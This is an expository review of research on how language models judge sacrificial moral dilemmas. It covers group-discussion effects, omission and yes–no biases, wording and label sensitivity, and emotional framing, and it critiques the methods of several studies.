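People who discuss sacrificial dilemmas in groups approve of more sacrifices than people who judge alone, perhaps because being in a group weakens the feeling that makes them refuse to push. If a model's refusal to push is anything like that feeling, it might also weaken in a group. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models approve of more sacrifices in groups, as people do.

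The six models tested were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. The last two are reasoning models. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated the proposed act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. Their instructions were to aim for a consensus and to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. Each copy then wrote a private reflection and a final rating.

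Discussion raised ratings in personal dilemmas (β = 0.594) but made no significant difference in impersonal ones. The coefficient is on a logarithmic scale and means that the odds of a rating at or above any given point were about 1.8 times as high in groups as for a model alone. For example, if a lone model had a 30 per cent chance of rating a sacrifice 4 or higher, a model in a group would have about a 44 per cent chance. Pairs and triads did not differ significantly from each other.

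The size of the shift varied a good deal between models.

| Model | Shift from solo to group (β) | Equivalent change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 times |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 times |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 times |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 times |

GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in triads. It was the strictest model when answering alone, with an average rating of 2.66 in personal dilemmas, while QwQ was the most permissive at 3.56. Both averages are below 4, the neutral point of the scale, so even QwQ leaned towards condemning these acts. Keshmirian and colleagues report no solo averages for the impersonal dilemmas, so we cannot tell how large the personal–impersonal gap was before discussion or how much of it discussion removed.

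One published discussion illustrates how the ratings rise. An enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children. The parent may choose which child, but if the parent refuses, the doctor will take both. The first copy of the model rates handing over a child at 2, citing guilt and complicity. The second praises this analysis, stresses that the parent is acting under duress, and gives a 3. The first then moves to 4, and the second moves to 5 after introducing "moral resilience". After that, the copies mostly repeat each other's phrases while their ratings gradually rise to 6. In their private reflections, they give final ratings of 7 and 6.

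Very little of this exchange is about how many children survive. Each copy treats the other's higher rating as a sign that its own was too low, and late in the discussion one suggests that "a higher score might be warranted" without giving a new reason. One transcript can't establish what happened in thousands of others, but it suggests a control the experiment lacks. The solo model wrote one argument, while each group member wrote six messages before its final reflection. If a lone model had reread and revised its own argument six times, its rating might also have risen, which would make repeated revision the cause rather than discussion with another copy.

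### Why human groups approve of more sacrifices

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for the human shift. Keshmirian, in earlier work with Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami, suggested that being in a group reduces stress and negative emotion, which fits Greene's view that an aversion normally holds people back. Others have suggested that groups reason more carefully, or that feeling socially connected makes people more willing to agree on a sacrifice. In 2025 Marta Rokosz and colleagues tried to distinguish between the explanations and concluded that groups give more weight to consequences. They found no sign that groups cared less about moral rules or were less reluctant to act.

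They used the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction. The ordinary footbridge case can't separate the three, because someone might refuse to push out of respect for a rule against killing or out of a general preference for doing nothing. The model therefore needs four versions of each story. The act brings more good than harm in two of them and more harm than good in the other two. Within each pair, a moral rule forbids the act in one version and requires it in the other.

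The calculation treats an answer as the result of up to three steps. The answer follows the consequences with probability C. If it doesn't, it follows the rule with probability N. If it follows neither, the person declines to act with probability I and otherwise acts. The chance of approving a forbidden but beneficial act is then C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

In one story with this structure from the Barabadi study, a hospital director's son is on a ventilator during the COVID-19 pandemic. The rows below show the story's four versions, and the percentages are invented approval rates. The first column sets C at 0.3, N at 0.4 and I at 0.5, and each later column changes only one of them.

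| Proposed act | Starting point | C up to 0.5 | N down to 0.2 | I down to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the son off; five patients live (forbidden, beneficial) | 51 | 65 | 58 | 59 |
| Take the son off; five avoid a painful but survivable illness (forbidden, harmful) | 21 | 15 | 28 | 29 |
| Move the son to save him; nurses catch a mild infection (required, beneficial) | 79 | 85 | 72 | 87 |
| Move the son to save him; nurses die (required, harmful) | 49 | 35 | 42 | 57 |

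All three changes make the sacrifice in the first row more acceptable, so that row alone can't show which change took place. In the second row, approval falls when consequences count for more and rises when the rule counts for less. The last two rows distinguish a weaker rule from a weaker preference for inaction.

Barabadi's group tested both models on these four versions. ChatGPT answered yes, no, yes and no, so it followed the consequences every time. Sonnet gave the same answers except in the third version, where it refused to move the son because of the risk to public health. ChatGPT accepted that a hospital director may take his own son off a ventilator to save five patients but would not push a stranger off a bridge to save five workers, although a strong aversion to causing death directly should have affected both cases.

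### What changed in the groups of models

Keshmirian and colleagues used the same four kinds of case to look for the cause of the shift in models. Averaged over the six models, the effect of discussion was significant only for acts that are both beneficial and in line with the rule (third row of the table, p = 0.045). They take this to mean that groups of models, like groups of people, gave more weight to consequences.

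The result doesn't really support that conclusion. More weight on consequences should also raise approval in the first row and lower it in the second and fourth. A rise in the third row could equally come from a weaker preference for inaction. Third-row cases also involve no conflict between the rule and the outcome, so a change in them can't explain why groups became more willing to break a rule and sacrifice someone.

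The results vary by model. GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting only of beneficial acts that break a rule, as in the footbridge dilemma. Llama groups became more accepting even of some decisions with the worst overall outcome. Because of such differences, Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the shift has different causes in models than in humans, with some models becoming less sensitive to norms and others more impartial between people.

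The evidence for impartiality is confusing. It comes from a questionnaire that separately measures equal concern for everyone's welfare and willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others. The article reports that discussion increased impartial concern overall, but its breakdown by model shows impartial concern falling in five of the six models, significantly in three. Willingness to harm rose significantly in five. If the breakdown is correct, discussion mainly made the models more willing to accept harm for a greater good. Groups also gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas based on historical events, including those where the harm was not lethal.

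### The emotion in the models' arguments

Keshmirian's group also looked at the language of the arguments. In people, emotional language, concrete language and a focus on harm tend to accompany deontological verdicts. The researchers conclude that these features did not explain the models' shift. The data support this well for concreteness, whose correlation with the ratings never exceeded 0.08 in either direction. Arguments that focused more on harm did get slightly lower ratings, with correlations of −0.16 to −0.19, which account for about 3 per cent of the variation.

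The evidence on emotion is less clear than the conclusion suggests. The researchers ran the arguments through two programs that label the emotion in a text. The first labelled 39 per cent of the solo arguments as disgust, but 19 per cent of the group arguments. More of the group arguments were labelled neutral, 51 per cent against 37, and slightly more were labelled fear, 24 per cent against 20. The second program found more approval in groups, 33 per cent against 12. An emotional explanation would predict less disgust and more acceptance of the sacrifice, and the appendix itself describes the change in emotion as "reflecting the Utilitarian shift".

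That doesn't show that the emotion caused the shift. A text arguing that an act is wrong will tend to use words like "horrific" and "abhorrent", and a program trained to detect disgust will pick them up, so the label may only be a rough measure of the verdict. To find out whether the language matters, researchers would still have to change it directly, for instance by having the copies discuss the dilemma in flat prose and checking whether their ratings still rise. The article also doesn't report whether the more emotional arguments came with lower ratings within the solo or the group condition.

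### Whether a refusal to push resembles an aversion

Several of these results fit the idea that models have something like the human aversion. Most models refuse to push but will pull the lever. Reasoning models approve of pushing more often than GPT-4o does, perhaps because deliberation can override the initial refusal. Discussion raises approval in personal dilemmas, where the aversion should be strongest, but has no detectable effect in impersonal ones.

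Each of them is also consistent with following a rule. *CORDA* includes a prompt that turns the dual-process account of the footbridge case into two ranked instructions: never cause direct physical harm to humans and, subject to that, minimise the number of people harmed. A program without feelings could follow these instructions and refuse to push. If the first instruction were absolute, discussion would not change the answer, so the models' behaviour looks more like a default that gives way to argument. A preference for inaction could also explain some refusals, but not the difference between pushing and pulling, since both are actions.

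The contrast between personal and impersonal dilemmas may only reflect where the ratings started. The models' solo ratings of personal dilemmas were low, between about 2.7 and 3.6. If discussion tends to draw extreme ratings towards the middle of the scale, low ratings will rise and ratings already near the middle will stay there. The impersonal dilemmas may well have started near the middle, and their missing averages would settle much of the question. Ratings in the published discussion went well past the midpoint, which counts against this explanation, but only one discussion was published.

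The group experiment also makes the human evidence harder to interpret. Copies of a language model presumably don't find it stressful to judge a dilemma alone, yet their ratings rose in groups, as people's do. The rise by itself is therefore not good evidence of reduced stress in models or people, and researchers who want to show that stress matters in human groups have to measure it.

Neuman's group thinks that the models, which have no bodies to recoil with, learned to refuse from the way human cultures describe personal force, and that safety training may have reinforced this. This explains the models' stated reasons well. It may not explain why GPT-4o's answers were nearly unanimous, because people disagree about the footbridge in the material GPT-4o learned from. Safety training is a more plausible explanation for the near-unanimity.

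The trapdoor version of the footbridge case would separate some of the remaining explanations, because it removes the personal force but still uses the stranger's death as a means. If a model's refusal to push is based on a rule against using people as a means, or against intentional killing, it should refuse to open the trapdoor just as firmly. If the refusal comes from something like the human response to personal force, the model should be noticeably more willing to open the trapdoor than to push.

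## Verdicts that move when the wording changes without any emotion

Rewriting a dilemma to make it more emotional also changes its length, its vocabulary and often the order of the facts, and any of these changes can affect a model's verdict. If approval of a sacrifice rises by ten points after someone adds grief to the story, the rise is weak evidence of an emotional effect until we know how much approval changes when someone adds the same amount of unemotional text.

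In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave models 687 moral choices with an obvious right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and put a short unrelated story before each. Some stories were unpleasant (a foul smell), some pleasant (a picnic) and some neutral (getting ready for work). Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, was almost 30 percentage points less likely to choose the right action after an unpleasant story than with no story. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered that probability by at most 9 points in any of the four models. So at least 20 of Llama's 30 points were not caused by the unpleasantness.

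Comparing against neutral stories can also increase the measured effect of unpleasant ones. In judgments of everyday acts, the probability that Google's small Gemma 3 would call an act wrong was 48 points higher with an unpleasant story than with no story, and 53 points higher than with a neutral story.

### Omission bias and the bias towards "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, documented two biases that could easily be mistaken for a moral objection. One is omission bias, the preference for harm that results from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm that results from acting. The other is a yes–no bias, in this case a tendency to answer "no".

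In their first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 22 dilemmas. Nine were about cooperation, such as saving water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than people in these. The other 13 set costs and benefits against a moral rule, as in assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and the models endorsed inaction in these more often than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they did so whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so strictness about rules alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

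The second study, with 474 people, used logically equivalent rewordings of the dilemmas. The omission bias appeared again, and most of the models, unlike the people, also leaned towards "no" whichever action it stood for. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the yes–no bias in the everyday dilemmas averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models. The models' omission bias was larger. They chose to help someone about half the time when helping required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it only required them to carry on as they were. People chose to help about half the time in both cases.

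The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from instruction tuning. A base model that answered more or less at random would also show no bias, so Centaur is the more convincing comparison. However, all three versions belong to one model family. *OMIT the Action* (2026), which proposes a broader test of omission bias, also objects that there were only 13 dilemmas and that they weren't chosen by a reproducible procedure.

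### One dilemma in two phrasings

Suppose you are in an important meeting and your roommate has a serious problem. A friend who thinks you should help will answer yes if you ask "Do I leave the meeting to help?" and no if you ask "Do I stay in the meeting?" A model that answers no to both questions contradicts itself, because the first answer means you should stay and the second means you should leave.

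Omission bias is harder to detect, because a model that prefers inaction will favour staying in the meeting under either phrasing, but so will a model that gives the meeting more weight. To distinguish the two, the experimenter needs a second situation in which helping is the inactive option, such as one where the meeting hasn't begun and you are already sitting with your roommate. The invented figures below describe a model that would help 60 per cent of the time without bias, but whose answers are shifted 20 percentage points towards inaction and 15 towards "no".

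| Situation | Question | Says yes | Advises helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the meeting | Do I leave to help her? | 25% | 25% |
| In the meeting | Do I stay in the meeting? | 45% | 55% |
| With the roommate | Do I leave for the meeting? | 5% | 95% |
| With the roommate | Do I stay with her? | 65% | 65% |

In the first situation, the model usually advises against helping under one phrasing and in favour of it under the other. Averaging the two phrasings removes the yes–no bias. The model then favours helping 40 per cent of the time when helping means acting, and 80 per cent when it means not acting. Averaging all four rows gives the original 60 per cent. Someone who asked only the question in the top row would conclude that the model gives little weight to helping roommates.

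### How either bias could produce a refusal to push

The usual footbridge question has the same defect as the top row. Answering "no" rejects the killing, but it also means choosing not to act, and the model may favour the word "no" regardless of the dilemma.

Neither bias can create the gap between the push and the lever on its own, but either can turn a mild difference in approval into a consistent refusal to push. If an unbiased model would approve of the lever 95 per cent of the time and the push 60 per cent of the time, a bias of either kind that divides the odds of "yes" by ten would lower approval to 66 per cent for the lever and 13 per cent for the push. At temperature zero, where a model always gives its likelier answer, the unbiased model would approve of both acts, while the biased one would always approve of the lever and always reject the push. This looks like an extreme form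 of the human pattern, even though the model would favour pushing without the bias.

Reversing the question, so that "yes" means leaving the man alone, would expose the yes–no bias but not omission bias, because leaving him alone is still inaction. Detecting omission bias requires a story in which the violent outcome happens unless the agent intervenes. For example, the agent might have just shoved a heavy cart across the bridge without noticing the man. Unless the agent hauls it back, the cart will knock him onto the track, which will save the five. Omission bias favours letting the cart roll, while an aversion to hurting him should favour stopping it. This case doesn't match the footbridge case perfectly, because the agent didn't mean the shove to hit anyone and people judge unintended collisions more leniently.

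### The trolley question asked four ways

Small changes to the question can make the personal–impersonal gap appear or vanish. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked two OpenAI models for advice 1,000 times on each of the two classic cases. GPT-4o answered yes to the lever 41.5 per cent of the time and never to the push. The reasoning model o1-mini answered yes to the lever 99.2 per cent of the time and to the push 40.1 per cent. The researchers took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

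In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Johannes Himmelreich repeated the work with four models and four wordings. The original wording names the trolley problem without describing it, asks "Should I pull the lever?" and allows only "Yes or No". One variation reverses the options to "No or Yes", another describes the story in full, and a third asks whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. He varied the footbridge case in the same way. The table gives the gap between the two cases in percentage points, calculated from his approval rates and counting refusals as non-approval.

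| Model | Original | "No or Yes" | Story described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 | 88 | 100 | 8 |
| o3-mini | 98 | 98 | 29 | 47 |
| o3 | 81 | 88 | 51 | 88 |

None of these wordings adds any emotion, yet the choice of wording can change GPT-4o's gap from 14 points to 100 and GPT-4o-mini's from 100 to 8. With 100 answers per wording, chance can't explain differences this large.

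Some of these changes in verdict are defensible. "Should I push him?" and "Is it permissible to push him?" are different questions, because an act can be permissible without being what you ought to do. GPT-4o-mini's approval of the push rose from 7 per cent on the first question to 92 per cent on the second, and this distinction could explain part of the rise. But the model also answered "yes" in the lever case when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers may reflect a bias towards "yes". Cheung and colleagues found the opposite bias in most models.

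GPT-4o's approval of pulling the lever was low mainly because it often answered neither yes nor no. Under the original wording, it refused 21 per cent of the time and gave no clear answer another 48 per cent of the time. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training that reacts to requests for advice. That can't be the whole cause, because approval also rose to 100 per cent when only the description of the story changed and the prompt still asked for advice.

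He also found by accident that GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever 30 per cent of the time on 5 March 2026 but 14 per cent nine days later, with the same prompt and the same model version. A researcher who ran the neutral stories one week and the emotional ones the next could have reported that drop as an effect of emotion.

### Who tells the story, and how the model has to answer

Trolley cases are short and famous, so they may be unusually sensitive to phrasing. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested longer, less familiar material, using 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum that Cheung and colleagues used. A separate model rewrote each post in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. They could also decline to give a verdict.

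| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same text again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A hint about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| The narrative voice | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Free advice instead of a fixed verdict | 55.0% |

(The system prompt is a separate message in which a developer sets up the model.)

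Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about unusually warm weather, change verdicts no more than chance does. That is slightly too generous to the models, because the figure for unchanged text counts every dilemma on which three runs weren't unanimous, while each edited version was run only once and compared with the majority verdict. Chance variation would be lower if it were measured the same way as the edits. The effects are small, but GPT-4.1's verdicts changed 7.3 per cent of the time after trivial edits, against 3.9 per cent for unchanged text, even though the second figure is inflated.

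Changing the narrative voice had a much larger effect. When the rewrite called the narrator "the main person" and told the story in the third person, 27 per cent of verdicts changed, and they tended to shift from blaming one party to blaming both or neither. The rewriting model had instructions to preserve the conflict, and two people who checked 100 rewrites of all kinds agreed that it had. But a third-person story also changes who is asking. Advice to someone about their own behaviour might reasonably differ from a judgement on a stranger, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva partly concede. In experiments on emotion, if the emotional version has a narrator who says "I" and the neutral version doesn't, the difference in voice alone could change about a quarter of the verdicts.

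The figures for the answer format need some discounting because they come from a smaller sample in which the researchers made the four kinds of blame equally common. This gives more weight to verdicts that blame everyone or no one, which change far more easily than the most common verdict, which blames the other party. The 55 per cent also includes errors by the program that sorted free advice into verdicts, a task on which two human readers agreed only 66 per cent of the time. Even so, the change had a clear direction, with models blaming the narrator in 38 per cent of cases when they had to give a verdict first and in 9 per cent when they could write freely.

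Changing a single sentence sometimes had a large effect on the verdict. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Most of the four models blamed nobody, but three blamed him after the rewrite replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". A model may treat such a remark as evidence about the narrator's character, so editing the narrator's remarks can affect the verdict, with or without emotion words.

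### When the label decides

Some models respond to the label on an option more than to its content. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and compared their preferences with people's. The two options in each question were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 2, then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model chose (B) almost every time it gave a usable answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

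A model that always picks the same label should show no preferences. Oh and Demberg traced the apparent preferences of such models to the way Takemoto's program generated the stories. In stories that pitted a larger group against a smaller one, Case 1 saved the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller one 2,086 times. A model that always chose Case 1 would therefore have saved the larger group three times out of four and seemed to prefer saving more lives, while one that always chose the other option would have seemed to prefer saving fewer.

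With balanced stories, the larger Llama 3.1 changed 20 per cent of its answers when only the labels changed, though some of those changes would have happened anyway at the temperature used. Reversing the order of the two options, with either kind of label, changed 4 per cent of its choices between people and pets but 73 per cent of its choices between young and old. Wording has little effect where a model has a strong preference. Emotional effects show most easily in dilemmas where approval can readily shift, so irrelevant changes are likely to shift approval in those dilemmas too.

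### Which changes ought to alter a verdict

A model's verdict should change when new wording changes a morally relevant fact. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues argue that a test of moral competence has to include both changes that matter and changes that don't. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, gives the example of lying to one's spouse. The lie is usually wrong, but not if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A model that condemns the lie in every version is stable but wrong about the party, while one that changes its verdict with the day is responding to an irrelevant detail.

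The order of "yes" and "no" and the label on an option, like the day of the week, should not affect a moral verdict. Emotional wording is harder to classify because it can introduce a fact that may justify a different verdict. A neutral control, which changes the wording without adding emotion, can't settle whether a shift was justified, but it can show whether the shift needs explaining.

A model can also identify what matters in a case and still waver about the verdict, because the same considerations can support opposite conclusions. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant material to 1,000 cases, including emotional stories from the set that Shaw and colleagues used. This changed how many morally relevant features eight recent models listed, but the features stayed much the same in meaning. The result is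 more hopeful than that of *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), in which several models were significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered from irrelevant detail. However, neither result concerns verdicts.

### A neutral rewrite of equal length

A study can separate the effect of emotion from the effect of rewording by using two new versions of each dilemma. One version adds emotion, and the other adds the same number of words, in the same place and voice, about something that should not affect the verdict, such as the colour of the trolley or the agent's route to work. Both keep every fact that bears on the decision. The difference between the verdicts on the two versions is the effect of emotion, and the difference between the verdicts on the neutral version and the original shows how much verdicts change with rewording alone.

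Researchers outside moral psychology already use parts of this design. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compares distressed users with neutral users who give the same facts. Distress raised six models' average endorsement of hasty decisions from 27.9 to 41.8, as scored by a separate model. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which studies illusions about time, compares passages stripped of their emotional or other cues with plain paraphrases, and keeps the lengths in each pair within about a quarter of each other. The matched stories in *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) would be less suitable here because they keep the characters and setting but replace a theft or betrayal with something routine, which changes the moral facts as well as the emotion.

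Comparing one neutral rewrite of a dilemma with one emotional rewrite can't separate the effect of emotion from the effect of wording. Suppose, with invented figures, that approval of a sacrifice is 34, 38, 45, 47 and 51 per cent under five neutral rewrites and 44, 50, 52, 58 and 61 per cent under five emotional ones. The average rises ten points, from 43 to 53 per cent, but a researcher who used only one rewrite of each kind could have found anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 27. Even with all ten, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 20 points. Sending each text to the model a thousand more times would barely narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from differences between the wordings. More rewrites would narrow it, and testing more dilemmas would show whether the effect extends beyond this one.

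For each text, researchers should also word the question so that "yes" means approving the sacrifice in half the calls and refusing it in the other half, and they should alternate the emotional and neutral versions in the same session. Otherwise, a bias towards "no" could keep approval so low that emotion couldn't reduce it further, and a change in the company's software could be mistaken for an effect of emotion.

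## Vivid descriptions of the suffering that breaking a rule would relieve

Vivid description can make people more or less willing to approve of a sacrifice, depending on whose suffering it describes. In the switch case, describing the terror of the one worker on the side track gives the reader a reason to leave the lever alone, while describing the terror of the five workers gives a reason to pull it.

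Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, vividly described the harm that the sacrifice itself would do. He gave 71 undergraduates 14 dilemmas in which harming one person would save a group of six. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the question is whether to smother her. The vivid version adds that the baby is "writhing around violently" and struggling to breathe. Students answered on a four-point scale from a firm no to a firm yes, and Bartels converted their answers to scores from 0 to 1.

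The average score was 0.45 for the standard wording and 0.37 for the vivid one. Another version, which put 20 people at risk instead of six, averaged 0.54, so a short description of the harm changed the score about as much as adding 14 lives did, but in the opposite direction. Vivid wording lowered approval in ten of the 14 dilemmas, but it made no difference in one and raised approval in three, including the footbridge case, where it went from 0.10 to 0.16. Approval fell from 0.53 to 0.19 in a dilemma about hostages and from 0.56 to 0.31 in one about a life raft. Those two dilemmas account for nearly two-thirds of the average fall, and only about 24 students saw each version of a dilemma.

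Mental pictures may be part of the explanation. In *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means* (2012), Elinor Amit and Joshua Greene used memory tasks to separate people who think more in images from people who think more in words. The visual thinkers disapproved more often of sacrificing one person for the good of others. In a second experiment, a task that interfered with visual imagery made people disapprove less, while a verbal task did not. A third experiment indicated that people tend to picture the harmful act. Greene explains in WGBH's *Why Mental Pictures Can Sway Your Moral Judgment* (2012) that people may hear a description, picture the event and then respond emotionally to the picture.

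If that is right, describing the people whom the sacrifice would save should give readers a competing mental picture and make them more likely to approve of it. Some human experiments have found this. A text-only language model has no obvious counterpart to a mental picture, so a similar shift in its judgments would need another explanation.

### Vivid details in 138 dilemmas

*Between Rules and Reality* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested whether models become more willing to break a moral rule when the text emphasizes the suffering that breaking it would relieve. The study started from MoralChoice, a collection of dilemmas in which one of a person's two options breaks a rule such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". These dilemmas are far less famous than the trolley problem, so a model is less likely to have learned a standard answer to them, although the training data of nearly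 all the models tested could have included the collection.

GPT-4o wrote up to three variants of each dilemma, and the researchers checked them by hand. The result, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 base dilemmas. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

- The emotional variant, which exists for 138 of the dilemmas, describes the suffering. The hostage story gains "their terrified screams and desperate pleas for help breaking through the recording".
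- The consequentialist variant (269 dilemmas) spells out the benefits. Killing the leader could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- The relational variant (178 dilemmas) makes the victims people close to the reader. The gang has kidnapped "your family".

Almost half of the emotional variants are about killing or breaking the law. Only two are about causing pain, and none are about cheating, so the results don't show whether vivid descriptions of suffering make a model more tolerant of cheating.

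Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models in November 2025, from small open models to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked about each text in three ways (choose A or B, compare the two actions, or write out the preferred action), put the options in both orders, and repeated each combination ten times, so each model answered each text 60 times. Averaging the answers reduces the influence of labels and option order, which had produced spurious preferences in the self-driving car experiments.

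Their main measure is the contextual preference shift:

shift = probability of the rule-breaking choice in the variant − probability of the rule-breaking choice in the base dilemma

Suppose a model chooses to kill the gang leader in 12 of 60 answers to the base dilemma and 18 of 60 answers to the emotional variant. The probability rises from 0.20 to 0.30, a shift of 0.10, or 10 percentage points. With 60 answers to each text, chance alone could move that figure by about 15 points either way, so a 10-point shift on a single dilemma is weak evidence of an effect. When the shift is averaged over 138 dilemmas, the margin shrinks to a little over one point.

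The way missing answers are scored can also create a shift. If a model gives no usable answer to a dilemma in one of the three formats, the researchers enter 0.5 for that format. A model that breaks the rule 10 per cent of the time in every format would score 0.10. If it then refused to answer the emotional variant in one format, its score would rise to 0.23, even though it had become no more likely to break the rule. This probably matters little for most of the models, which refused or gave invalid answers less than 5 per cent of the time, but it matters more for Llama 2, which did so much more often.

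### How far the models moved

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule in all three kinds of variant. Most of the average shifts were between 0.05 and 0.15. The table gives the averages for each developer's models in percentage points, based on the 108 dilemmas that have all three variants. The bottom row is the average across developers, weighted by each one's number of models.

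| Models | Emotional | Consequentialist | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (4) | 8.2 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Anthropic (3) | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek (3) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Mistral and derivatives (4) | 6.9 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| Alibaba's Qwen (4) | 5.8 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Meta's Llama (4) | 4.0 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| All 22 | 6.5 | 10.4 | 5.3 |

Models from the same company also differed from one another. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the set, had an emotional shift of only 3.7 points, less than half the company's average. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were generally less sensitive to context than older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models were more sensitive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unusual in responding more to emotion and relationships than to consequences.

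The emotional shift also seems to increase with model size. Among models of known size, the average shift was 4.6 points for those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 9.2 points for the larger ones. But there were only four larger models, and two of those were versions of DeepSeek-V3.

Even models that keep strictly to the rules in the base dilemmas break them more often when the text is vivid. Sauter and Schirmer plotted each model's average rule-breaking in the emotional variants against its average in the base dilemmas, and concluded that the size of the shift doesn't depend on how strict the model is. But their fitted line suggests that stricter models may shift more. It predicts a rise of about 9 percentage points for a model that breaks the rule 20 per cent of the time in the base dilemmas, and of 5 to 6 points for one that breaks it half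 the time. The difference isn't statistically significant with 22 models, but that isn't evidence that the shifts are equal.

The emotional and consequentialist variants also often reversed the choices of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, even though these models seldom had base preferences close to 50–50.

### People's answers to twenty of the dilemmas

Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, showing each person one version of each dilemma. People broke the rule 57 per cent of the time in the base versions, whereas most of the models usually followed it. All three variants made people more willing to break the rule.

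| Variant | People's shift | 95 per cent interval | Average of the 22 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 12.2 | 5 to 19 | 5.3 |
| Emotional | 10.5 | 4 to 18 | 6.5 |
| Consequentialist | 8.3 | 4 to 13 | 10.4 |

People shifted their judgments most when the victims were close to them and least when the text spelled out the benefits, and the models showed exactly the reverse order. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that models give more weight to justifications stated in words, while people respond more intuitively to feelings and relationships.

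The order of the variants for humans is uncertain, though, because the intervals overlap too much for 20 dilemmas to establish which variant affects people most. The researchers also told participants to go with their immediate intuitions, which may have favoured emotion over a calculation of benefits. Participants were mostly young (71 per cent were under 35), and 86 per cent had a European cultural background. The models' averages in the table come from 108 dilemmas, whereas people answered only 20.

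For emotional variants alone, people and models appear to have shifted in the same direction. The models' average shift was smaller, but it falls inside the human interval, so the survey doesn't show that vivid suffering affects models less than it affects people.

### Whether the same dilemmas moved people and models

Two judges can have the same average shift even if their judgments shift on completely different cases. In this invented example, people and both models each have an average shift of 10 points.

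| | Dilemma 1 | Dilemma 2 | Dilemma 3 | Dilemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Model A | 22 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Model B | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

To detect this, Sauter and Schirmer ranked the 20 dilemmas by how far each moved people and again by how far each moved a model, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation would be 1 for model A and −1 for model B. A correlation of 0 would mean the dilemmas that moved people most were no more likely than the others to move the model.

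For the emotional variants, the six models in their main comparison ranged from −0.118 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.608 for OpenHermes, a small model derived from one of Mistral's. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.195), Qwen3-8B (0.372), DeepSeek-V3 (0.414) and GPT-4o-mini (0.497). These six look more human-like than the full set of 22 models, with an average of 0.33 compared with 0.13. Eight of the 22 were below zero, and Qwen3-4B was the lowest at −0.333.

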